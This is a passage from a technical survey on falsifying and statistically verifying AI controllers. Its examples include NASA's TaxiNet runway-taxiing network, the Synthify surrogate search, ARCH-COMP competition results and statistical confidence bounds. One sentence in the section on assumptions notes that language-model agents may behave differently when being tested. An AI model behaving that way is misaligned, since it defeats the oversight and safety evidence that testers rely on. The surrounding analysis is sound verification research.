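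The main search needed only random sampling, not an optimiser, because nearly 45% of the roughly 4,000 runs violated the property. Finding out why they did was harder. VerifAI records the conditions and margin of every run in a table, and Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin against each condition in turn.

In one cluster of failures, between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the aircraft veered completely off it, with margins around −30 m. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings. The researchers attributed the early-morning failures to dim light.

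The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Too much brightness could not be the reason, because the network did very well at noon. Comparing images, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter. They then varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The shadow is the best supported of the three diagnoses, because the team tested it by removing the suspected cause, which they did not do for dim light or the hidden markings.

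The team retrained with new images from the same Scenic program, using no more images than before. This produced the two networks described in the previous section, which succeeded in 82% and 83% of runs. Performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but the aircraft still went wrong at the intersection. The team then trained a third network, taking half of its images from the stretch around the intersection and 35% from the first 400 m, where the earlier networks had also performed poorly. The third network met the property in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. It still typically strayed by several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway.

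Feeding failures back into training did not reliably help. The team took the network that succeeded in 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. The success rate rose to 85% with general images, stayed at 82% with images from conditions where the network tended to fail, and fell to 73% with images of the intersection alone.

Those failure-prone conditions came from the study's only directed search, which used cross-entropy sampling. This method gradually raises the probability of drawing conditions like those that gave low margins. After about 1,200 runs, it was drawing 79% of starting positions from between 1,400 and 1,600 m, a tenth of the runway. The intersection is in this stretch, which the search found without a map of the airport.

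All the success rates come from one simulated runway, and the retrained networks were tested on the same mixture of conditions used for the first two networks' training images. The figures could be quite different at another airport. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

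### Searching on a cheaper copy

Four thousand runs of 30 seconds add up to more than 33 hours of simulated taxiing. If failures were a thousand times rarer, finding them this way would take far longer. Each trial takes less computation on a surrogate, so the program searches for violations there and runs only the promising candidates on the original system.

Synthify, the tool that Shi and colleagues built, replaces the AI controller and keeps the simulation of everything else. In their self-driving example, PSY-TaLiRo had spent 79% of its time executing the controller's neural network. Synthify replaces that network with a one-line program:

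steering = 0.207 × heading − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

To find the three numbers, Synthify starts from random values and tries many slightly altered sets. It compares the steering each set produces with the network's and moves towards the sets that match best. Next it splits the safety property into its limits, here two for heading and two for distance, and picks one limit for each search. Nine times out of ten it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the limit with the lowest margin so far. Working on one limit at a time also avoids mixing signals of different scales.

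Synthify then uses simulated annealing to search for a violation with the one-line program in control. If it finds a violation, it repeats the run with the original network. If the violation recurs, Synthify reports it. If not, the violation is spurious, and Synthify adjusts the coefficients so that the program behaves more like the network in that situation.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on eight simulated systems, from a cart balancing a pole to a platoon of eight cars. Synthify found a violation in all 50 searches on each system. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 54.5% of searches on average, and in none on three of the systems. Shi and colleagues took the eight systems from a published set of 15, leaving out the other seven because they had never failed in earlier experiments. Synthify's 100% success rate therefore applies to systems already known to be unsafe and does not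 indicate how well it finds rare failures.

On the five systems where PSY-TaLiRo succeeded, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds to find a violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2, a factor of 12.8. Most of that difference comes from one system, a platoon of four cars, on which the times were 1.0 and 129.2 seconds. On the other four, the averages were 3.0 and 9.2 seconds, so a factor of three is a fairer expectation.

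Both tools had the same number of searches, so speed does not explain Synthify's higher success rate. When Shi and colleagues removed the one-line program and searched on the real controller, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7%, about the same as PSY-TaLiRo's. Perhaps the program, being a cruder controller, gets into difficult situations more easily and so leads the search to them, but their experiments don't establish this.

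A surrogate can apparently be useful without being very accurate. Shi and colleagues scaled the controllers' outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured the average difference between program and network. The difference was largest for an electronic oscillator, at 0.40, yet that system produced no spurious violations. A drone with a difference of 0.10 produced 6.3 per 50 searches, the most of any system.

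Synthify works for controllers that take a few numbers as input. The full TaxiNet takes images, so a linear program would need a coefficient for each of the 216,000 colour values in an image. Shi and colleagues name image inputs as the method's main limitation.

Synthify reruns every candidate violation on the original controller, so an error in the surrogate may waste a run but cannot produce a false report of a violation. However, if the original fails under conditions where the surrogate does not, the search may never try those conditions and so miss the failure. The count of spurious violations measures only the wasted runs. Counting the missed failures would require searching the original system as well.

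The competition results illustrate both the gains and the losses from searching on a surrogate model. ARIsTEO, a tool designed for models that take hours to simulate, fits a simple linear formula to a single run, searches the formula for violations, and refits it whenever a violation found this way does not occur in the original model. On one requirement for an engine's fuel control, it reported violations in all ten attempts, after an average of about six runs of the original model, while random sampling found none. On three of the transmission requirements, where tools could choose the shape of the input freely, random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts and ARIsTEO in none. The most likely explanation is that a linear formula approximates a gearbox poorly.

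### How often the tools disagree

Eight tools took part in the 2026 competition, which allowed ten attempts at each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner because no tool had a definite advantage over all the others. The results are only loosely comparable because the teams ran their tools on their own machines, some tuned them separately for each requirement, and PSY-TaLiRo's results were carried over from 2025.

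Many of the requirements are so easy to violate that they don't distinguish between the tools. With a fixed format for the inputs, random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts on 15 of the 29 requirements, and found none on eight others. The input format can matter more than the optimiser. Random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in all ten attempts with the fixed format, after about 20 simulations on average, but in only one of ten with the free format.

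*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) added five artificial models to make the benchmark harder. Each was trained on signals that satisfy a chosen formula. In 2026, random sampling found no violation in three of the five.

Results vary widely on the harder requirements. One is that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With the fixed format, random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA found no violation in ten attempts each, while ForeSee succeeded in eight. GLLMPro, a new entrant, found a violation on its first simulation in all ten attempts. It gives a language model, GPT-5, the requirement, the input names and the margins of earlier runs, and asks for new inputs to try. Knowing what a throttle does is enough to suggest full throttle with the brake off. GLLMPro's prompts kept the original signal names, so GPT-5 may have used such general knowledge.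 It may even have memorized a solution, because the competition's reports have been public since 2017. An unfamiliar system with uninformative signal names would be a better test.

Most of these models have conventional controllers. One exception is a model in which a neural network positions a levitating magnet. With a slightly relaxed position tolerance and a fixed input format, GLLMPro found a violation in all ten attempts, ForeSee in five, random sampling in four and ARIsTEO in one. Another exception is a steam condenser with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. None of the tools tested on it found a violation.

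Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, studied AI controllers more directly. They took nine industrial systems with conventional controllers, trained replacements by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and ran four search algorithms on both versions, 30 times each with a budget of 300. For every algorithm there was a system that it never falsified but another algorithm did. On an engine's fuel control, the ranking even reversed with the controller:

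| Search algorithm | Conventional controller | One of the AI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CMA-ES | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| SOAR | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

An engineer who had chosen simulated annealing because it worked on the old controller would have found nothing wrong with the new one.

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for AI controllers. The reversals support this, because the failures in those cases are known to exist. Systems on which all four algorithms found nothing are weaker evidence. For example, every search on a steam condenser with the conventional controller found a safety violation in the first simulation, but none found one with any of three AI controllers. The AI controllers may simply be better, since they avoid the brief overshoot that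 makes the conventional one fail.

### What a found violation proves, and what an empty search leaves open

A reproducible counterexample refutes the property for the system that was run. Fremont and colleagues refuted their property for TaxiNet in X-Plane, using simulated lighting and shadows. They argue that such failures could easily arise in the real world, unlike failures caused by altering individual pixels. That is plausible for a shadow or a runway intersection, but confirming it would require tests with a real camera.

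A counterexample can fail to reproduce for mundane reasons. The competition's organisers replay submitted inputs on a separate platform, and they could not confirm ARIsTEO's violations of the fuel-control requirement, which applies only to throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs were just below that limit, but they were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the export file, which made them invalid. Another tool, FalCAuN, ignores part of what happens between sampled moments, so its verdict can differ from that of the original formula, and some of its results failed the replay for this reason.

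An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. One competition requirement concerns five cars in a column, where the gap between the last two must keep returning to at least 8 and stay there for five seconds. Part-X, an algorithm within PSY-TaLiRo, found no violation in ten attempts. It also estimates the share of permitted inputs that violate the property, and it put both 95% bounds on that share at zero. Under the same input format, ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten attempts. On another requirement for the same cars, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts and still gave zero for both bounds. It derives these bounds from a statistical model fitted to the margins, which can miss a small failing region entirely.

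If a program draws 1,500 runs independently from a stated distribution and none fails, statistics gives an upper limit on the failure rate under that distribution. If an optimiser chooses the runs, each choice depends on earlier results, so the number of runs alone gives no such limit. The share of an optimiser's runs that fail is also not the failure rate under the original conditions. By the end of the cross-entropy search on TaxiNet, for example, about eight in ten runs started near the intersection, compared with only one in ten under the original conditions.

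## What passing runs prove statistically

Statistical model checking means running a system many times under randomly drawn conditions and using the results to bound the probability that it violates a property. A series of passes supports a numerical bound because the engineer fixes the distribution of conditions before the first run. Its strength depends on the number of runs and on assumptions that are easy to break.

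### When every run passes

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is ε or more, this chance is at most (1 − ε)^n. To rule out such a failure rate, the engineer makes n large enough that this chance is no more than a small number δ:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − ε) is negative. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 687.3, so 688 runs without a failure rule out a failure probability of 1% or more with 99.9% confidence.

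The confidence describes the test, not the particular aircraft that passed it. A system that fails in at least 1% of runs has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If a team tested 10,000 designs that all fail in exactly 1% of runs, about ten would pass, even though none of them is good. The probability that a system is good after passing also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

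Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only increases the number of runs from 299 to 688. Reducing ε has a much larger effect, because the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε. He and Schumann needed three minutes for each simulated run down the runway, so 688 runs would take 34 hours. Excluding a failure probability of one in a million with 99.9% confidence requires about 6.9 million runs, which would take 39 years on one simulator or two weeks on a thousand in parallel.

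The formula also gives the failure rate that a given number of passing runs can rule out. Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations of the small TaxiNet, and the aircraft was never more than 1.02 m from the centreline after 20 seconds, so all 400 runs met Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. If the runs were independent, they rule out a failure rate of 0.75% or more at 95% confidence, and of 1.7% or more at 99.9%.

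### When some runs fail

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, handles any number of failures. After k failures in n runs, its upper end is the failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is δ/2. Its lower end is the failure probability at which the chance of k or more failures is δ/2. An engineer who needs only the upper end can use δ instead of δ/2. One failure in 688 runs then gives an upper limit of 1.33% at 99.9% confidence. With one failure, it takes 920 runs to exclude a failure probability of 1%.

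A simpler textbook interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. After 688 passes with no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval has no width, so the formula implies that the system never fails.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a statistical method sound only if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Its survey of the default methods in existing tools found that five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities when the user fixes the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user fixes the precision. The paper recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval over the 1959 Okamoto bound, which is sound but requires more runs than necessary. For a precision of one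 percentage point at 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs and the Clopper-Pearson interval at most 9,701.

Averages are harder to estimate reliably than probabilities. Budde and colleagues tested a textbook confidence interval on a model whose average comes almost entirely from a rare, very large outcome. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. That is also the chance that 500 runs include an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000, so the interval probably contained the true average only when the sample included the rare outcome.

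### Bounding the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every possible limit at once. For each limit x, compare the share of runs that stayed within x with the true probability of staying within x. The chance that the two differ by more than ε for any x is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Here ε is an allowed error in a probability, not a failure rate. To keep the chance below β, the engineer needs

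n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) applied this to the small version of TaxiNet in *SAVER*. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise disturbs every pixel of every image. They required the aircraft to be within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m of taxiing, with 90% probability. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 381 runs, which took two hours. They concluded that the system does not meet the requirement.

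That verdict could mean either that the runs refuted the requirement or that they left it undecided. The band is 10 percentage points wide on each side, so the runs refute the requirement only if fewer than about 80% of them ended within 1 m. Between 80% and 100%, they neither refute nor confirm it. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues do not report what share ended within 1 m. Confirming the requirement with this band would have taken 381 passes out of 381, whereas the exact binomial bound would have allowed 20 failures. The band is stricter because it covers all limits at once, although only one is of interest here.

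SAVER also computes how far the limit would have to move for the requirement to hold. DKW gave an extra 0.9 m, for a limit of 1.9 m. Scenario optimisation, whose formula requires only 126 runs, gave an extra 1.25 m, for a limit of 2.25 m. The DKW limit is lower but has a weaker guarantee. SAVER picks it so that 90% of the sampled runs fall within it, and subtracting the band's error leaves a guarantee of only 80%. The scenario method takes the worst run in the sample as the new limit, which guarantees the full 90% with 99.9% confidence.

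The scenario method's formula requires more runs than necessary here. The worst of n runs falls short of the true 90% limit only if all n runs do, and the chance of that is 0.9^n. The zero-failure formula therefore applies, and 66 runs are enough. Conformal prediction, which a later section uses to bound a surrogate's errors, relies on a similar argument about ranks.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW confidence band to bound quantiles and tail risk together without dividing the confidence between them. On a model with 17 billion states, 1,000 runs placed the 30% quantile between 10 and 11. Bounding the average over the worst 1% of runs takes 18,445 runs at 95% confidence, because the band must be narrower than one percentage point. With fewer runs, the worst 1% could all be unseen and lie at the largest physically possible offset.

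### What the bounds take for granted

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent, that their conditions follow the operating distribution, and that the system tested is the one that will be deployed.

Runs are not independent when they share a condition. Suppose fog occurs on 5% of days and the aircraft fails in every foggy run and no others. An engineer draws the weather for ten days and simulates 69 runs on each, 690 in all. If the runs were independent, a system with this 5% failure rate would almost never pass them all. But the engineer has sampled the weather only ten times, and ten random days include no fog 60% of the time, in which case every run passes.

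Passing runs can be misleading when they are sampled from the wrong distribution of conditions. The original TaxiNet network failed nearly 45% of runs across the day, but almost every late-morning run succeeded, so testing only at that hour could easily have produced a long series of passes.

Some methods deliberately sample from a distribution that differs from actual use. NASA's SYSAI can place new runs where its statistical model predicts the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This is sensible because each run takes three minutes and the method needs few runs to map the boundary. However, the share of these runs that fail is not the failure rate in actual use, and the same is true of runs chosen by an optimiser. If failing conditions make up 2% of actual use and the tool samples evenly on both sides of the boundary, about half the runs fail. An engineer can estimate the failure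 rate by combining the finished map with the operating distribution, but the estimate then depends on the accuracy of the map, and the binomial formulas no longer apply.

The bound also stops applying when the system is changed, even if the change is meant as an improvement. Fremont and colleagues took a network that succeeded in 82% of runs and trained it further on images of the runway intersection, and its success rate fell to 73%. Even with unchanged software, the bound may not hold in use if the system behaves differently when it is being tested, which is a particular concern with language-model agents.

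### Looking early and testing again

The formulas also assume that the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the engineer plans 688 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 920 runs because that number allows one. A system that fails in exactly 1% of runs now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing is 0.17% instead of the intended maximum of 0.1%.

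A sequential test is designed to allow early stopping. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares an acceptable failure rate p₀ with an unacceptable rate p₁ and keeps a running score. A failure adds ln(p₁/p₀), and a pass adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative. With p₀ = 0.1%, p₁ = 1% and a 0.1% probability of each kind of wrong verdict, a failure adds 2.30, a pass subtracts 0.00905, and the test accepts at −6.91 and rejects at +6.91. It accepts after 764 runs if all of them pass, and each failure along the way adds about 254 more. A network that fails 45% of its runs would typically be rejected after about nine. If the true rate lies between p₀ and p₁, the test can give either verdict, so it is sound only for a user who accepts that uncertainty.

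A confidence sequence lets the engineer check the results at any time and stop for any reason. It gives an interval after every run, and with probability 1 − δ all the intervals contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the internal workings of neural networks, gives a simple construction. It assigns an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval after run n. These probabilities add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). After 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, that is 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.3 for the same type of bound with the number of runs fixed in advance.

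*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that estimate a model's probabilities from samples, check whether the resulting bounds are tight enough, and keep sampling if they are not. Most of these methods use the full error allowance again at each check, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Their own tool uses confidence sequences and needed on average a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best tool needed. Correct statistics did not require more samples here, because the older methods were also wasteful in other ways.

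Repairing a system and testing it again raises the same problem. A design that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-run test set at 95% confidence. A team that keeps altering the design without improving it has about an even chance of passing by the fourteenth attempt.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) presents a program that trains a controller for a simulated robot, tests it on random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set and repeats. When a test finds no failure, the program certifies with confidence 1 − δ that the controller's failure probability is at most ε. In the experiments, ε and δ are both 1%. The published algorithm uses the same δ for every test, but the proof considers only the last test. Over K rounds, the chance of certifying a controller whose failure probability exceeds ε could therefore approach K times δ.

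In practice the certificates are probably safe. With ε and δ at 1%, the zero-failure formula requires 459 passes, but Curcio and colleagues write that their controllers passed well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. A controller that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so the loop would need more than 200 rounds before the total chance of wrongly certifying such a controller reached the 1% that δ allows.

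In the safety part of the test, 19 of 25 published controllers failed. This doesn't show that those 19 fail in more than 1% of scenarios, because a single failure is enough to lose the certificate. A controller that fails once in 1,000 scenarios on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

To make the guarantee cover the whole loop, the program can give each round part of the remaining allowance. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) do this for an unlimited number of batches in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. The first batch gets a fraction f of the total, and each later batch gets the same fraction of what is left. If f is one half and the total is 1%, the zero-failure test grows modestly, by about 69 runs per round, from 528 in the first round to 1,148 in the tenth.

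### Rare failures

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% requires observing about 100 failures, which takes ten million runs. Importance sampling and splitting produce rare failures in fewer runs.

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then corrects for this by weighting each run. A run's weight is the probability of its conditions under the operating distribution divided by their probability under the sampling distribution. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

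By the end of the cross-entropy search on TaxiNet, 79% of runs started in a stretch near the intersection where 10% would normally start. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.10/0.79, or 0.13, and each of the others has a weight of 0.90/0.21, or 4.3. Suppose that in 100 new runs from this distribution, 60 of the 79 that start near the intersection fail, and 6 of the other 21 fail. The raw failure rate is 66%, but the weighted estimate is 33%.

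The method assumes that the operating probabilities are known, since they appear in every weight. The sampling distribution must also cover every condition under which the system can fail. If the sampler never draws rain, the estimate omits failures in rain, and this can't be detected from the data. If the sampler draws some conditions too rarely, the estimate depends heavily on a few runs. For example, if those conditions make up half of actual use but only 0.1% of the sample, each run in them has a weight of 500. In a sample of 1,000 runs, one failure under those conditions then adds 50 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

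Splitting keeps the operating distribution and divides the path to failure into stages. To estimate how often an aircraft leaves a runway whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, a program might set levels at offsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 m. It runs the simulation from the start and saves the state whenever a run reaches 2 m. It then launches new runs from those states, records how many reach 4 m, and repeats the process up to 10 m. If one run in ten reaches each next level, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 5,000 runs at each level, 25,000 in all, the error is about 10% in the ideal case.

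Splitting only works if the simulator can save a state and restart from it, and if events after the restart are still partly random. SAVER's test meets the second condition because every image receives new noise. If only the starting conditions are random, all copies of a saved state repeat the same future, and the program has to vary the starting conditions instead. The levels must also mark progress toward the failures that matter. If an aircraft usually leaves the runway after a slow drift but occasionally after a sudden sharp turn from the centreline, the sharp turns would give few early signs. A splitting run could miss them and return a precise-looking estimate that covers only the slow drifts.

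### One failure in a billion hours

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the reliability required of life-critical software. The usual target for civil aircraft is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take 6.9 billion hours without a failure, or nearly 790,000 years, by the zero-failure calculation. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take almost 800 years.

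Butler and Finelli also considered ways to avoid such long tests. One is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove faults, but checking that the trend continues to very low failure rates would require the same infeasible tests. Another is to write several versions of the program and have them vote on the output. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot assume independence. Measuring how often the versions fail together would again require an infeasible test.

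Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, writing in the same year, largely agreed about the limits of testing. They treated the failure rate as uncertain and updated their estimate of it using the test results. An observer who begins with no strong opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Much stronger conclusions require evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the software was built.

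In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use that outside knowledge more exactly, by combining an ordinary component with a second one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the first component fails on one demand in 1,000, and the probability that the second contains any fault is one in 1,000, then the probability that both fail on the same demand is at most one in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a fault-free component never fails, however difficult the input. This doesn't require assuming that the components fail independently, which was the flaw in voting between versions.

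In the taxiing system, the simple component could be the monitor that He and Schumann describe. It is conventional software, certified separately, that watches the network and switches to a fallback when the network cannot be trusted. Testing can support the network's figure, since about 6,900 passes exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000. The monitor's figure is a judgement based on inspection and proof, and no test on this scale can confirm it. For the monitor to have "no faults", it would also have to catch every dangerous error of the network, which would be hard without access to the aircraft's true position.

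Butler and Finelli's arithmetic has held up. The replies explain how other evidence can support a stronger claim than testing alone, but each relies on a number that testing did not supply. The argument is much weaker for less demanding targets. A large computing cluster could complete enough runs to support a claimed failure probability of one in a million per run, although the result would only describe behavior in the simulator.

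### Sharing the error budget

A system usually has more than one property to check. If each of ten separate bounds is wrong with probability δ, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10δ. The union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total at or below δ by allowing each property only δ/10. For ten properties, each with ε = 0.01, and a total δ of 0.001, the zero-failure number rises from 688 to 917. The same 917 runs can be used for all ten properties, because the union bound doesn't require the verdicts to be independent. The Šidák correction does, and D'Argenio and colleagues point out that it saves very little.

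The same rule applies to a long scenario divided into parts. If part i has a failure probability of at most εᵢ with confidence 1 − δᵢ, the whole scenario has a failure probability of at most the sum of the εᵢ, with confidence of at least 1 minus the sum of the δᵢ. With five different parts and an overall target of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, an equal split gives each part ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.0002. Each part then needs 4,255 passing runs, for a total of 21,275. If each part lasts a fifth as long as the whole, these runs take as long as 4,255 complete runs, about six times the 688 needed without splitting. Splitting therefore takes longer for a single scenario, but it saves time when many scenarios share the same parts, as when four kinds of road form 1,024 different sequences of five.

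For the sum to be valid, each part's bound must hold for the states in which the system enters that part. A car that has just left a roundabout may reach the next intersection slower and at a different angle than one that starts there. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) correct for this with importance sampling. They simulate a car with a neural driving policy separately on straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts, then reweight the runs on each part so that the starting states match the states in which the car leaves the part before. They also carry over how far the property has progressed, for instance whether the car has already used the one near-stop that a rule allows.

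They compared the method with whole-scenario simulation on 28 combinations of scenario and property. With 15 minutes of computing per scenario, the method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs, and its estimates were on average 2.9 percentage points from their long-run values, against 3.9 for whole-scenario simulation. When both methods had the same total computing time, the errors were nearly equal, at 3.8 and 3.9 points. The gain came from reusing runs, which is consistent with the budget arithmetic.

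The published results are point estimates and show signs of systematic error. In the worst case, the method estimated a probability of 42.6%, while 1,000 complete simulations gave 31.0%, a gap far larger than chance would explain. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the states where the parts join. For the two safety properties, the method made the system look safer than it was in nine of ten scenarios with a fixed sequence of parts, overestimating the probability of satisfying the property by up to 7.8 points.

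A part of a scenario can also differ between tests that call it by the same name. In complete simulations of a straight followed by an intersection, the car obeyed the near-stop rule in 66.5% of runs. If the same intersection followed the straight a third of the time, with a curve or a roundabout otherwise, the car could obey the rule in at most 88.8% of runs, even if it never broke the rule elsewhere. In complete simulations of that mixed scenario, it obeyed the rule in 97.7% of runs, so the two tests cannot have used the same kind of intersection under the same conditions.

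## Surrogate models and what they stand in for

A bound on how often a system fails does not show which conditions make it fail. Testing every combination of six conditions, with 20 values for each, would take 64 million runs, or 365 years of simulated taxiing at three minutes a run. With a surrogate model, an engineer can run far fewer of these combinations and predict the results of the rest.

Let g(x) be the result of running the system under conditions x, for example an aircraft's largest distance from the centreline. A surrogate is a second function, ĝ(x), that takes less computation and is usually fitted to a finite set of runs. The check then uses ĝ in place of g. This definition does not limit how much ĝ can differ from g under conditions where the system has not been run.

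A simulator such as X-Plane also imitates something else, but people wrote its equations from what they know about aircraft and light. When NASA fits a surrogate to runs in X-Plane, the surrogate's error is the difference between it and X-Plane. The difference between X-Plane and a real aircraft is an additional source of error. A digital twin models one particular object, such as a single aircraft with its worn tyres, and engineers keep updating it with data from that object. It may contain a simulator, a surrogate or both.

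Unlike a surrogate, an over-approximation returns a range guaranteed to contain the right value. Suppose the limit is 1.5 m and the largest offset in a run would be 1.6 m. A surrogate might predict 1.4 m and miss the violation. An over-approximation's range, such as 1.1 to 1.9 m, must include 1.6 m, so it cannot miss the violation. However, it might return the same range for a run that peaks at 1.4 m, which would raise a false alarm.

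### What the surrogate replaces

Surrogates differ in how much of the system they replace, and this determines which questions they can answer.

| Replaced by the surrogate | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The map from conditions to the margin | Under which conditions does this property fail? |
| The dynamics (how the vehicle moves) | Does a property of the motion fail, with this controller or another? |
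| The controller | Which conditions are worth trying on the real controller? |
| The camera and scene | Is the loop safe for every image the surrogate can produce? |
| The whole loop, as a small automaton | Can a forbidden sequence of states occur, or how probable is it? |

The first kind of surrogate replaces the largest part of the system and gives the least detail about each run. It returns only one number per set of conditions, so it cannot show when the aircraft strayed or what the network estimated then. Checking a new property usually requires fitting a new surrogate, although a surrogate for the largest offset can be used to check any limit on that offset.

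A surrogate for the dynamics produces a whole trace, so the checker can evaluate many properties on it. However, the surrogate's errors can accumulate. If it turns the aircraft 0.1 degrees too far every second and nothing corrects the steering, after 20 seconds the heading is off by 2 degrees and, at 5 m/s, the position is off by about 1.7 m. Yuning He's slides, *MARGInS*, describe a neural network that imitates the motion of a Boeing 747-100. NASA's tool MARGInS, the predecessor of SYSAI, in effect used a second surrogate to search for conditions in which the network's output differed from a detailed simulator's by more than the requirements allowed.

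Synthify replaces a controller with one-line programs in its searches. Katz and colleagues trained an image generator that replaces the camera and scene. A later section covers the proofs built on this generator.

An automaton is a machine that moves between a finite number of states. If its moves have probabilities, as in the Markov chain for TaxiNet, it can be used to calculate how often something happens, while a deterministic automaton can only show whether it happens. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents MELA, a program that learns deterministic automata from recorded signals. One of the paper's two test systems monitors a router for attacks and is always in one of five states, ranging from "safe" through "warning" to "alert". During an attack, it must move in stages from safe to warning to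 alert.

MELA first runs the system on random inputs, then divides each numerical input into a few ranges that correspond to different states. For the number of traffic flows, it chose three ranges, divided at 454 and 3,500. It arranges the traces as a tree in which each trace is a path from the root, and merges compatible states that have the same output until a small state machine remains. If the machine predicts unseen runs accurately enough, MELA checks the requirements on it. Otherwise, MELA collects more runs. The verdict can be "satisfied", "violated" or "vacuously satisfied", which means that the property holds only because its trigger never occurs. Compared with ranges chosen by experts, MELA's ranges produced machines with about half as many states and transitions and about 42% higher accuracy.

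Such a machine is not an over-approximation, because it may lack behaviour that no run displayed. Merging states also adds sequences that no run contained, so a violation found in the machine may be an artefact. Suppose the router's monitor jumped straight from safe to alert whenever the flows exceeded 50,000. Ordinary attacks would visit all five states without triggering this jump, and MELA stops generating inputs when further runs reach no new states, so it could miss the jump. The machine would treat 50,000 flows like 3,500, because both fall in its top range. It could then satisfy the requirement while the real monitor violates it.

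### How SYSAI chooses its runs

SYSAI is NASA's tool for the first kind of surrogate. It passes conditions to the system, receives a result and updates a statistical model, which determines the next conditions to try. The result can be a pass or fail, a number such as the largest offset, or a time series.

The model is a dynamic regression tree. An ordinary regression tree divides the space of conditions into boxes by a series of questions, such as whether the aircraft starts more than 3 m to the right and whether its nose points outwards. Each box has its own simple model, which may be just the average result of the runs in it. When a new run is added to a dynamic tree, the box it falls in may stay as it is, split in two or merge with its neighbour. SYSAI keeps many such trees, drops those that predicted the new run badly and copies those that predicted it well. The model's uncertainty is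 high where the surviving trees give different predictions.

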